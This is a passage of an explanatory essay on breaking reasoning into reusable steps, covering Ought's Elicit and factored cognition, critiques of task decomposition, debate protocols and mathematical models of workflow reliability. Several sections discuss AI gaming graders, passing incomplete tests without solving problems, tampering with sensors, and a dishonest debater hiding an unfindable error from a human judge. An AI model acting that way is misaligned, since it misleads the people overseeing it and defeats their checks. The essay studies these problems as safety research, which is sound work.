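# Breaking cognitive work into reusable steps so that people can automate their own reasoning

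## What it means to break thinking into reusable steps

Task decomposition means splitting work into smaller pieces that someone can do separately and then put back together. Managers and programmers do it every day. In artificial intelligence research, the pieces are often steps of reasoning. A language model (a program that reads and writes text) answers many small questions, and a person or another program combines the answers into a reply to a larger one. People who build such systems hope to get better answers than a model gives when it answers the whole question at once, and to see which step caused a wrong answer.

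In 2022, Ought, a nonprofit lab of about ten people, had an unusually ambitious version of this idea. It was building Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them. Elicit has since become an independent company. Ought's plan for the tool, published that year as *Elicit*, started with literature reviews. Eventually, Ought wanted to "surface the building blocks of many cognitive tasks" so that users could "automate their own reasoning processes".

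A cognitive task is anything a person does mainly by thinking, such as deciding whether to take an iron supplement. It can be split into subtasks, each with a stated input and output. For example, a subtask might take a paragraph and return a yes or no. A building block is a subtask defined well enough to reuse in many tasks. Elicit's literature review used about ten subtasks, including search, summarization, classification, extracting details such as the sample population, and finding criticism of a study in papers that cite it. Surfacing these building blocks means moving them out of the engineers' code and making them available to users, who can then apply them to tasks the engineers never planned for.

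Users then join blocks in the order in which they would work through a question themselves, and models carry out the steps. The result is a workflow, a fixed sequence of subtasks in which the output of one feeds the next. Much of the promise is that users can automate their own reasoning. A tool that ran Ought's idea of a good literature review might be very useful, but it would automate Ought's reasoning rather than the user's.

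### The comparison with programming

Ought's *Elicit* page, a shorter public description of the tool, says that language models supply the building blocks for cognitive work, much as programming languages supply them for exact computation. Ought planned to study researchers, build the blocks they needed, and let users "string them together".

A programmer who wants a list of names in alphabetical order calls a sorting function that somebody else wrote. She can use it without reading its code because she knows what it takes in and what it gives back. For a long time no comparable function existed for a request like "tell me in one sentence how this abstract answers my question", but language models now provide one.

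The comparison with software functions is weakest on exactness. A sorting function gives the right order every time, but Ought's staff estimated in 2022 that about 10% of Elicit's one-sentence summaries were misrepresentations, a rate they called unacceptable. Anyone who builds with these blocks therefore has to measure how well they work. For each new block, Ought's staff had to create a gold standard (a set of answers accepted as correct), collect training examples from contractors, and score the model's output. For a search block, a natural score is sensitivity, the share of relevant items that it finds.

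### One question, split all the way down

In a public question session in August 2022, a reader asked Ought what a typical small task would look like. The staff gave the example "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. Researchers care about this because people who know which treatment they got may report different results. Ought's staff said that questions about the strength of evidence take up big chunks of researchers' time.

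Lightly reworded, the split looks like this:

- Was this a double-blind study?
  - Were the participants blind to their treatment?
    - Did the study use a placebo?
      - Which paragraphs of the paper have to do with placebos?
        - Does this one paragraph state that there was a placebo?
    - Did participants know whether they were in the placebo group?
  - Were the researchers blind as well?

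The work runs from the bottom up. At the lowest level, the model answers one narrow question about a single paragraph, which is its entire context, meaning the text it has in view during a subtask. Ought's staff imagined a reply with a confidence level and the phrases most relevant to the answer. That reply is used to answer the question about the placebo, whose answer is used for the question about the participants, and so on to the top. Each transfer is a handoff, in which one worker, human or model, passes a result or summary to the next. The supporting phrases let the next worker check the answer, since a "yes" alone doesn't show whether the paragraph stated something clearly or only mentioned it in passing.

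Ought went on to build the placebo branch, as described in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). It started from the method that Elicit then used, which picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a model answer from that. This method correctly identified whether a trial had a placebo in 71% of 48 trials. All 14 errors were on trials that did have one, and each time the search step had missed the paragraph that showed this most clearly. The new version asked the model about each paragraph separately and answered yes only if at least one paragraph indicated a placebo and none indicated that there wasn't one. The program also answered the question using descriptions of the groups in the trial, then merged the two results. Accuracy rose to 98%, and nearly all of the gain came from the paragraph-by-paragraph questions.

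Two details qualify that result. The combining rule depends heavily on accurate answers to the small subtask, since one paragraph misread as a denial overrides any number of correct readings. And a crude program that looked for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, so this particular question hardly required a language model. Reppert and colleagues replied that keywords fail on vaguer questions, such as how closely participants followed their treatment, which papers describe in many different ways.

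Some parts of the tree would work for other questions with little change. "Which paragraphs have to do with placebos?" can become "Which paragraphs have to do with funding?", and the check on a single paragraph can be changed in the same way. The question about what participants knew is useful only for trials. The top step, which says that a study is double-blind when both groups were blind, is useful only for deciding whether a study is double-blind.

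Reppert and colleagues reused pieces this way. One block ranked paragraphs by comparing them in pairs, then answered from the best ones. They used it both to list the groups in a trial and to describe what the placebo consisted of. They also applied a procedure they had developed for medical trials to 100 questions about papers on language processing. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 38% for Elicit's existing method.

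A finished tree can become a block in a larger one. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) sketches how someone might find out whether iron supplements would help them. The person clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each study for relevance, design and risk of bias, and discards those that fail a check. They then summarize the remaining studies, or relax the question and search again if none remain. The double-blind tree fits inside the check for bias, and it would fit equally well inside a review of caffeine or antidepressants.

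### Who splits the task?

Someone has to decide how to break a task into a tree of steps. Reppert and colleagues say this could be the tool's developer, its end user, the language model, or some combination of these.

Ought's engineers broke Elicit's literature review into subtasks and specified which depended on which (extracting a paper's claim, for instance, had to wait until the papers were ranked), and software scheduled them. The placebo program was developed similarly. The team read papers, noticed how they themselves decided whether a study had used a placebo, and wrote that down as a procedure that left a few choices to the model. Users of such tools benefit from the developers' careful thought about method but take no part in it.

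The model can also split up the task as it works because, as Ought pointed out, decomposition is just another subtask. In an example from the 2022 plan, a researcher asks how caffeine affects longevity. Elicit would propose finding the 1,000 most promising papers, keeping those published after 2015, picking out the randomized trials, and dropping any with fewer than 100 participants or without human subjects. The researcher could then edit this procedure by adjusting the thresholds or adding steps before looking at the results.

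Having the model split the task has since become a standard design for agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as searches or edits, towards a goal. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) calls this design "orchestrator-workers", in which a central model splits the task and hands the subtasks to specialized worker agents. An agent can also load a skill when a task needs it. A skill is a reusable written procedure, sometimes with scripts attached.

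Ought had the user in mind in its sentence about building blocks. From late 2022, the lab wanted to let people automate their own workflows, with 2024 as the milestone. The plan describes a researcher who searches a personal library of papers, extracts the open research directions, rephrases them as questions, and checks academic databases to see whether anyone has worked on them. No developer could anticipate every routine like this, but the researcher has to know the routine well enough to describe its steps.

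Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *ALLOY* that people know how to do their routine web tasks but find it demanding to describe them in detail. They sort existing ways of building agent workflows into programming frameworks for developers, visual platforms where people connect blocks on a screen, and systems that generate a workflow from a written description. The visual platforms come closest to what Ought promised, but Li and colleagues object that these platforms assume users can already translate what they know into logical steps.

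Their own system, Alloy, lets people demonstrate the steps instead. In their example, a shopper looks up a phone, reads the maker's specifications, and searches for reviews on Reddit. Alloy records this in the browser, infers the subtasks, and draws them as a graph. The shopper can rearrange the graph, save it, and adapt it to another product with a short instruction. A model still draws the first version of the graph, but it bases that version on what the user did.

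The promise was that users would split up their own reasoning, but in most of what Ought and others built, the developer or the model does the splitting. This affects how much reasoning people delegate to an AI system instead of doing it themselves. Someone who designs a workflow and has a model run it delegates the execution, while someone who accepts a ready-made workflow also delegates the decision about which steps the question needs, which may well be the harder part of the thinking.

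### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of a worry about training AI systems. People can teach a model by showing it good answers or by judging its answers, but for some tasks, such as setting economic policy, nobody can do either reliably. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed to "amplify" the human judge with copies of the model being trained.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a procedure in which a person H answers a question Q with help from copies of a model X. H thinks of a useful subquestion, and a copy of X answers it. After repeating this a fixed number of times, H uses the subanswers to answer Q. Christiano and colleagues call the combination of H and the copies Amplify^H(X), and they train X to predict its answers. X then becomes a better assistant, so H can handle harder questions.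 X can keep improving as long as H with several copies of X does better than X alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written algorithm, instead of a person, split every problem into smaller ones. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers, but the researchers acknowledged that this did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

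Ought had taken up that question earlier in 2018, building on Christiano's proposal. The home page of its *Factored Cognition* project opens with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself who work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy has 100 assistants too. What could and couldn't this group work out? Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done as many small, mostly independent subtasks, each with little context.

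To try this with real people, Ought designed what Andreas Stuhlmüller called "cognitive workspaces" in a May 2018 talk. A participant sees one question and can take notes, write a reply, or ask subquestions, each of which goes to a different participant. Everyone has a short time limit, perhaps 15 minutes, and knows only what the workspace contains. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a small example. A participant who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks one person for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. The participant then asks a third person to add these two numbers and another 5,019, which gives 1,761,669.

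The design included reuse from the start. If someone had already handled a workspace, the system would repeat the earlier action instead of asking another person. Stuhlmüller left open how broadly the method would apply. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook looked especially hard, because a reader normally approaches it with concepts built up over many earlier exercises.

By March 2022, Ought was describing Elicit's architecture as factored cognition, with language models doing the small tasks. Elicit was supposed to keep the steps so that people could inspect them, whereas in Christiano's scheme the tree of subquestions helps train a model that may end up solving the problem quite differently.

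When a system's reasoning steps are visible, a supervisor can look at the steps or only at the final result. Process supervision, as *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term, means checking or training each step, while outcome supervision covers only the final result.

Whether breaking work into reusable steps is a good idea depends on whether the combined result is correct and how delegating the work affects the person delegating it. Many small answers may not add up to a sound large one, because each could be wrong and is based on only part of the problem. A workflow could be accurate and still leave its user less able to notice when it fails. Writing down the steps could also teach the user a good deal, even if the resulting workflow is mediocre.

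## The case for visible steps and the objections to it

Ought wanted the steps of a workflow to stay visible because it thought people would often have no other way to judge an AI system. Its argument starts with ordinary cases where people trust a result they can't compare with the truth. For example, archaeologists date the oldest stone tools from the sediment around them, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve a record of the earth's magnetic polarity. Ought points out that they trust the date because they can follow the reasoning that led to it.

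### Why supervise the steps?

Many important questions in policy, long-term planning and theoretical research resemble the archaeologists' question. For example, nobody can score a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades in time to train a model on the score. Outcomes are easier to measure for other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or changing someone's mind in a short conversation. Ought reasoned that if developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at persuasion long before it becomes good at foresight. But a supervisor can check whether a forecaster found comparable cases and interpreted them correctly without waiting thirty years to see whether the forecast was right.

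Ought also worried that outcome training rewards whatever raises the score. Developers can't write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they use a stand-in, such as a person's rating of the result. A result that only seems good can then score as well as one that is good. As systems become more capable, tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions may become easier for some of them than doing the work.

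In its 2022 question session, Ought tied this danger to end-to-end training, in which one feedback signal adjusts all parts of a system together. For example, MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Because training adjusts all the components jointly to find winning moves, this component need not represent the game in a way that a person could read.

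Small steps are also easier to test. For a question like "does this paragraph state that there was a placebo?", developers can collect many examples like those the model will meet, and testers can search for inputs that fool it. A small model may be enough for such a step, which in Ought's view leaves less room for undetected scheming. Builders could then reason about the whole system from parts they know do the right thing.

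All of this assumes that people can break a long task into short subtasks that make sense on their own, which Ought called the fundamental problem. Ought didn't expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely, but thought that using less of it would help. For instance, a business adviser could imitate decisions that looked good to a careful supervisor before the results were known, and use an opaque predictor of long-term returns only to choose among options that seemed about equally good.

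This argument has a gap, because the person who supervises a step is also a grader. A model that earns approval for its steps will learn to propose steps that look good. Ought's case therefore depends on people spotting a bad small step more easily than a bad final result, so it relies heavily on the claim about testing.

### Is a large workflow easier to understand?

Ivan Vendrov doubted that this claim holds as systems grow. He compared a system trained for a known outcome in a known environment with an equally capable one made of thousands of lines of human-written code. He thought he could probably predict the trained system's behavior and failures much better. An adversary could find inputs that break either system, but developers can probably generate such inputs automatically for the trained one and guard against them. If he is right, people might do better to spend their limited supervision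 time describing the outcome precisely.

Knowing a system's training goal helps less in situations unlike those in training. According to one comment on Ought's post, developers who optimize an outcome without insight into the process risk a system that misbehaves in new situations, and they have ordinary commercial reasons to care about that.

On a small scale, the placebo program supports Ought's case. Its developers could see that the search step was at fault, so they knew what to replace. With only an accuracy figure, they would have known that something was wrong but not what. But the program had only a handful of steps and a simple rule for combining the answers. Vendrov had large systems in mind, where every step can be clear and the interactions between steps can still be surprising. The evidence that testing is easy is good for single steps but much weaker for large systems built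 from them.

### Finding the split

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in August 2022 that people are bad at dividing up thinking. He called the piece a rant and warned that it conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view. When a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract, the owner knows what the business needs but little law, and the lawyer knows the law but not quite what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. For centuries businesses have had good reasons to close this gap, but he sees no general method for doing so.

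Wentworth attributed the failure to a scarcity of good coordination and of good interfaces between one person's work and another's, rather than to office politics, since he thought most people in bureaucracies were honestly trying to help. He argued that a very large tree of workers could make things worse. Someone far down might send up a wrong but compelling answer, and others would pass it on because it seemed urgent. A bigger tree would produce more such answers, and the one people were most inclined to pass on could reach the top. Wentworth also cited Ought's experiments with people, which had discouraging results.

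Copies of an AI model may have fewer conflicting interests than office workers, and a designer can work out one careful protocol for all of them, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols but replied that anyone who relies on it should make the protocol central to the proposal and test it on people now.

Other critics pointed out that companies regularly do what no individual could. Wentworth answered that a hundred people working for a month put in a hundred times the hours of one person, and that any one of them may do a large chunk of the thinking. Factored cognition has to work without anyone doing a large chunk. He granted that many problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But anyone who relies on factoring to align AI (to make it reliably do what people intend) has to split every part of that problem, and one part that can't be split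 could spoil the result.

A short argument on the other side, which its author offered for discussion without endorsing it, is that if a group of intelligent, motivated and conscientious people could solve the alignment problem, then AI systems that imitate the group and share out the work should be able to solve it too. I don't think a group's ability to solve a problem together shows that strangers could solve it in fifteen-minute pieces. The members of a good research group improvise, and they may talk for months and read each other's drafts.

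Wentworth's objection is weak against the double-blind tree, because researchers already knew how to tell whether a trial was double-blind and Ought's staff only had to write the steps down. But Ought also wanted help with questions like "Does this plan have problematic long-term consequences?", for which nobody has a dependable list of steps. Such questions most need process supervision because they lack outcomes, yet people often don't know how to split them into steps.

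### Knowledge that nobody thought to ask for

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has a more specific explanation of why splitting fails. He thinks of a person's understanding as millions of small routines, most of them idle until a relevant situation comes up. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because the exceptions come to mind when they matter, such as when the programmer sees a file path.

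Byrnes compares this with a team meeting. Someone proposes an idea, and a colleague remembers trying it last week and tells the group it didn't work. Under factored cognition, the colleague would have presented a report and left before the idea came up. Nobody could have asked for the missing fact in advance, because nobody knew it would matter. Similarly, in engineering, the best fix for a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, and noticing this takes someone who understands both.

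Defenders can reply that when work is split well, most of the knowledge used in one part doesn't have to be passed to the others. A chess player might ask an assistant to examine a candidate move. If the move lets the opponent checkmate in four turns, the assistant can just answer "that move is terrible", and the player doesn't need the analysis behind it. Similarly, a team of programmers can write a third of a large system with only a short description of what the other parts accept and return.

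This works where a short answer exists. People often don't know where the short answers are until they have thought about a subject for a long time, and Wentworth made a similar point. A designer can give each worker more context or let workers come back with questions, but the pieces then become larger and harder to check.

Byrnes later found that supervisors would similarly lack context under a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In that proposal, a system may think privately for hours before it proposes a step. An auditor occasionally judges how good a proposed step looks, without carrying it out, and that judgment helps train the system. Suppose the system is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier about the temperature at which its factory tempers steel. The auditor can't tell whether this is an excellent idea or a waste of time without knowing a great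 deal about the project. Training on such judgments also discourages good moves that no supervisor understands. Byrnes's example is move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go program that played moves experts said their teachers would have punished.

He agreed that the proposal removes one danger. If the real-world effects of an action never feed back into training, training can't reinforce a grab for power that succeeded. But he expected a severe loss of ability, perhaps enough to keep the system from getting anything significant done.

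### Errors that nobody can find

A chain of reasoning can mislead everyone who inspects it, even when the work is split sensibly and the steps are clear. Researchers found this problem while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The debaters break their disagreement into ever smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. A dispute about a large program might narrow to which version of a library the company uses, and the judge can settle that without understanding the rest of the code.

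*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests in which people acted as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no fix for it and thought it might also limit Christiano's scheme for amplifying a human judge.

It can arise even when the original question is easy. For example, suppose two debaters see someone drop the right key for a lock into a box of 1,023 similar keys while the judge is out of the room. The dishonest debater claims that no key in the box opens the lock, and splits this into two claims, one about each half of the box. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but must guess which one to dispute. After ten rounds of halving, one key remains and the judge tries it. The key opens the lock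 only if the honest debater guessed correctly every time, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Otherwise, the key fails and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

If the honest debater protests that there must be an error somewhere, the judge can't tell whether that is true, because anyone can say the same about any long argument, including a sound one.

Someone reading a workflow with several hundred steps is in much the same position as the judge. Every step they check may look fine even though the conclusion is false. Making each step easy to check doesn't help much if there are too many to check and nobody knows where to look.

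One remedy is to require the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), describes an earlier protocol of this kind, in which a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Requiring every step gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge needs to see only a small part of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explains that for some problems, the version a person could judge is too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version another AI system could judge is short.

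Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the honest side has to do. In their new protocol, a prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's number is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

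In the box of keys example, Bob would say that each half has a 50% chance of not containing the right key. Those numbers don't support Alice's claim that the key is in neither half. To defend her claim, she has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, but she doesn't know where the key is either. She therefore loses, although under the old rules she could win because her opponent didn't know where the key was.

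Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win this game if she has a stable way to split the problem into subproblems she can solve. They also prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. In the proof, Alice first commits to a strategy, and the researchers then construct a suitable Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself.

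The results cover only yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a machine could check in a limited time T with the help of human judgment on small points. They also assume that this judgment is correct. In complexity theory, this class of questions is written NTIME^O(T) ∩ coNTIME^O(T), where O stands for the human judgment. It is far from clear that a thirty-year forecast belongs to this class.

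The stability condition requires that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims not have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 steps that all have to hold is unstable. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. A stable argument can tolerate some errors. For example, a programmer might supply so many tests that the code probably works even though Bob is unsure about each one. When every efficient split of a problem is unstable, the protocol rejects even a correct argument, which makes it less useful but no more vulnerable to deception.

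The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim holds given others. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected the definition in the July 2026 revision, which uses the probability of each subclaim alone.

The proof is about idealized players and doesn't establish that training would produce a good enough Bob. But people who build workflows can already use the idea of stability. A conclusion that holds despite doubt about several steps deserves more trust than one that needs every step to be right, even if a reader finds all the steps equally convincing.

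### Ought's forecast and what followed

Ought recognized that end-to-end training might overtake its process-based approach. In 2022, it judged that process-based systems were still ahead, because most software used little machine learning and used it for small jobs such as ranking search results. But in computer vision and language processing, researchers had started with structured systems and then replaced them with end-to-end training, which worked much better. Ought thought the same could happen to a workflow if engineers started with a meaningful decomposition and then adjusted every part to raise one overall score. As the score improved, the parts would stop doing the jobs their names described.

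Which approach prevailed depended partly on investment. OpenAI and DeepMind had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and Ought expected the pressure towards outcome training to ease as process-based systems improved. Stuhlmüller wrote in *My notes for managees at Ought* that decomposition might turn out to be safer, but only if it could keep pace with end-to-end methods as systems grew.

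Ought also hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that blurred the roles of its parts. A commenter on Ought's post questioned why the system's maintainers would design it to do so when they were under pressure to raise the final score, and suggested that lower costs might do more to keep systems modular. For example, a robot maker could train one network to turn camera images directly into arm movements, or join a general vision network to a general movement network. The second option is likely to be much cheaper because many products can share the cost of training.

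Outcome training then advanced quickly. From 2024, developers taught language models to reason by letting them write long chains of thought and rewarding correct final answers, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek largely used this method to train DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. Developers have since trained agents by rewarding them for completing whole tasks.

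These models write out their steps, which makes them look a little like what Ought wanted. But in this kind of training, nobody specifies the steps or grades them individually. The model learns whatever chain of thought tends to lead to a rewarded answer.

This progress most weakens the hope that decomposed systems would keep up. In 2022, Ought said that models were barely capable enough to stand in for crowd workers, so small subtasks were a practical necessity as well as a safety measure. Now developers can often get a good answer to a hard problem without splitting it in advance.

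The point about missing outcomes still stands, since software cannot check a thirty-year forecast against an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A model might apply what it learned from checkable problems to forecasts and policy. If that works well, people will need process supervision less, but without those outcomes they will have trouble confirming that it has worked.

Ought's worry about pleasing the grader applies to these models. A proof checker is harder to fool than a person, but software tests can be incomplete, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

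Small steps are easier to test, but that only helps people who still build systems out of them. Many do, and they often put an outcome-trained model inside each step. Ought described a similar arrangement in 2022, citing the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of AI services that have clearly defined roles while outcome training shapes each one internally. The user of such a workflow can read what passes between steps, but has to judge each step by how often it has been right.

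## Mathematical models of when splitting a task makes it more reliable

The product rule, which multiplies the steps' chances of success, gives a first estimate of how often a whole workflow is right. At 99% per step, 100 dependent steps with independent errors all succeed about 37% of the time, and the chance first falls below one half at 69 steps. For a 99% chance of getting all 100 right, each step would have to be right about 99.99% of the time.

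A model that writes out 100 steps in one long answer can go wrong at any of them, so splitting a task doesn't create this problem. Splitting can change how likely each step is to fail, and it lets people catch an error before it affects later steps. But it also adds handoffs, where information can get lost. Researchers have recently built several mathematical models to work out when the gains exceed the losses.

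### How well the product rule fits

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this product rule to AI agents, measuring a task's length by the time a person would need for it. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it has a half-life, like a radioactive element. Such an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task, which would make agents do better on long tasks than a half-life predicts.

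*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the usual data can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. These data record only whether the agent finished each task, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate differs between tasks. The long tasks that an agent finishes will mostly be the ones with low failure rates, so its failure rate will seem to fall with length even though it stays constant within each task.

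Zhao also tested whether a step is as likely to succeed in a long task as in a short one, as the product rule assumes. The language model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations. At each step, it multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. Each long chain had 48 steps, and the short version consisted of the first 24. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when more steps followed. Later experiments showed that most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). A second model showed an even larger drop on longer chains.

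When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate fell back to about the level of the short chains. This is good evidence for splitting, but the new task started from the correct 24th value, and in ordinary use somebody would have to check that value first.

Errors also make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain part of this gap, because they cause both the first failure and the next one.

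The product rule ignores that an agent that notices a mistake may be able to fix it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, it survives 100 steps about 10% of the time. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, it survives about 60% of the time.

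Real agents may repair errors much less often than that. Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests that people who build workflows shouldn't count on later steps to correct earlier ones.

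### Voting on every step

A simple way to make a step more reliable is to run it several times. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe their system MAKER, which does this for each step of a very long task. It repeatedly asks a language model the same small question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Then the right answer wins with probability

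p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The reason is that every sequence of votes ending with the right answer k votes ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio doesn't depend on how long the voting took, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. At p = 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 with a single vote, 970,299 to 1 with a lead of three, and about 96 million to 1 with a lead of four.

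Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At 99% accuracy per move, requiring a lead of three votes leaves an average of about one error in the whole solution, so the chance of a perfect run is about 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%.

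The extra reliability requires few votes. At this accuracy, reaching a lead of four takes just over four votes per move on average. Each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of choosing the correct move by 99, so a task with many more steps needs only a slightly larger lead.

Voting requires small steps because votes count together only when the answers match exactly. If each worker made 1,000 moves at a time, two workers would rarely agree on all of them. At 99% accuracy per move, the 20-disk puzzle would then be more than 10,000 times as expensive, by Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

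The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without special training in long reasoning. About 1 in 1,000 of its short answers was wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough. MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Nearly every move took only a few votes, but move 10,241 took 18. The rules required moving disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues published two of the wrong answers, and in both the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the pile, for the top disk and tried to put disk 13 on it.

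This is an impressive result for a small model, but the conditions were favorable. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long procedure. They gave every worker the strategy in advance, so the model never had to work out the steps. It was also easy to tell whether two proposed moves matched. The model was more likely to choose the right move than any particular wrong one, and its errors were mostly independent. When they ran it twice on 10,000 sample steps, it got no step wrong both times.

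Another puzzle shows how quickly voting can fail when errors repeat. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces swap places along a line of squares, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several models the correct strategy and had them make one move at a time. Most moves caused almost no errors, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. When a move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11 and only 16% with n = 12.

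More votes make a move less reliable when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and one wrong answer has the other 60%, the right answer wins about 23% of the time when voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, and about 2% when the required lead is ten. So a method that handled a million moves can fail on a puzzle with fewer than 200 because of a single hard step.

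Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model slightly more context. When votes on a move differ, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes votes on the disputed move from these plans. A bad move sometimes leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which the model can then correct. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 13. Splitting the task into the smallest possible steps had removed information the model needed to notice its mistakes. But a Qwen model did worse with the longer plans, solving 84% of puzzles with n = 14, compared with all of them when voting on single moves.

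The hard moves also mostly differed from model to model, so a vote among several models might do better than a vote among copies of one.

Even rare shared errors limit how much voting can improve reliability. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, consider a case where 5.5% of answers are wrong and, with probability 0.12, all the votes on a step are copies of a single answer. Unlimited votes would still leave an error rate of 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7% per step. At that rate, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error would be about 52%.

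### Long contexts and lossy handoffs

MAKER could start a fresh worker at every move because a short list of disks completely describes the state of the puzzle. In most work, a handoff loses some information. Anchan and Sen's main model compares that loss with the harm a long context does to a worker who never hands anything off.

Anchan and Sen use the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions are c0 = 1,000 tokens long, and each transaction adds k = 400 tokens (k no longer counts votes). If a new agent takes over, it starts with the instructions and a summary of s = 300 tokens. Anchan and Sen measure unreliability by g, the negative natural logarithm of the chance that a step succeeds. When the error rate is small, g is nearly equal to it, and adding up g over the steps is equivalent to multiplying their chances of success.

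In the example, g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c, where c is the number of tokens in the agent's context. Each handoff adds a loss of h = 0.02, about the same as a 2% chance of ruining the task.

A single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in view at transaction t, so its g is 0.007 + 0.002t. Its error rate starts just below 1%, reaches 5% at the 22nd transaction, and is about 19% at the hundredth. If a new agent handles each transaction, every agent after the first has 1,700 tokens in view, so its g is 0.0105, or 0.0305 including the handoff.

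From the 12th transaction on, a new agent is therefore the safer choice for the next step. By then, however, the split system has accumulated losses from 10 handoffs, and it takes another 10 transactions to catch up. Over 21 transactions, the losses total 0.609 for the single agent and 0.619 for the split system. Over 22, they total about 0.660 and 0.650, which correspond to success rates of 51.7% and 52.2%. One-step agents therefore overtake the single agent at 22 transactions, as Anchan and Sen calculate.

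Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. In their model, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h / 0.000005k), which is 4.5 here. The same assumptions give these chances of reconciling the whole ledger:

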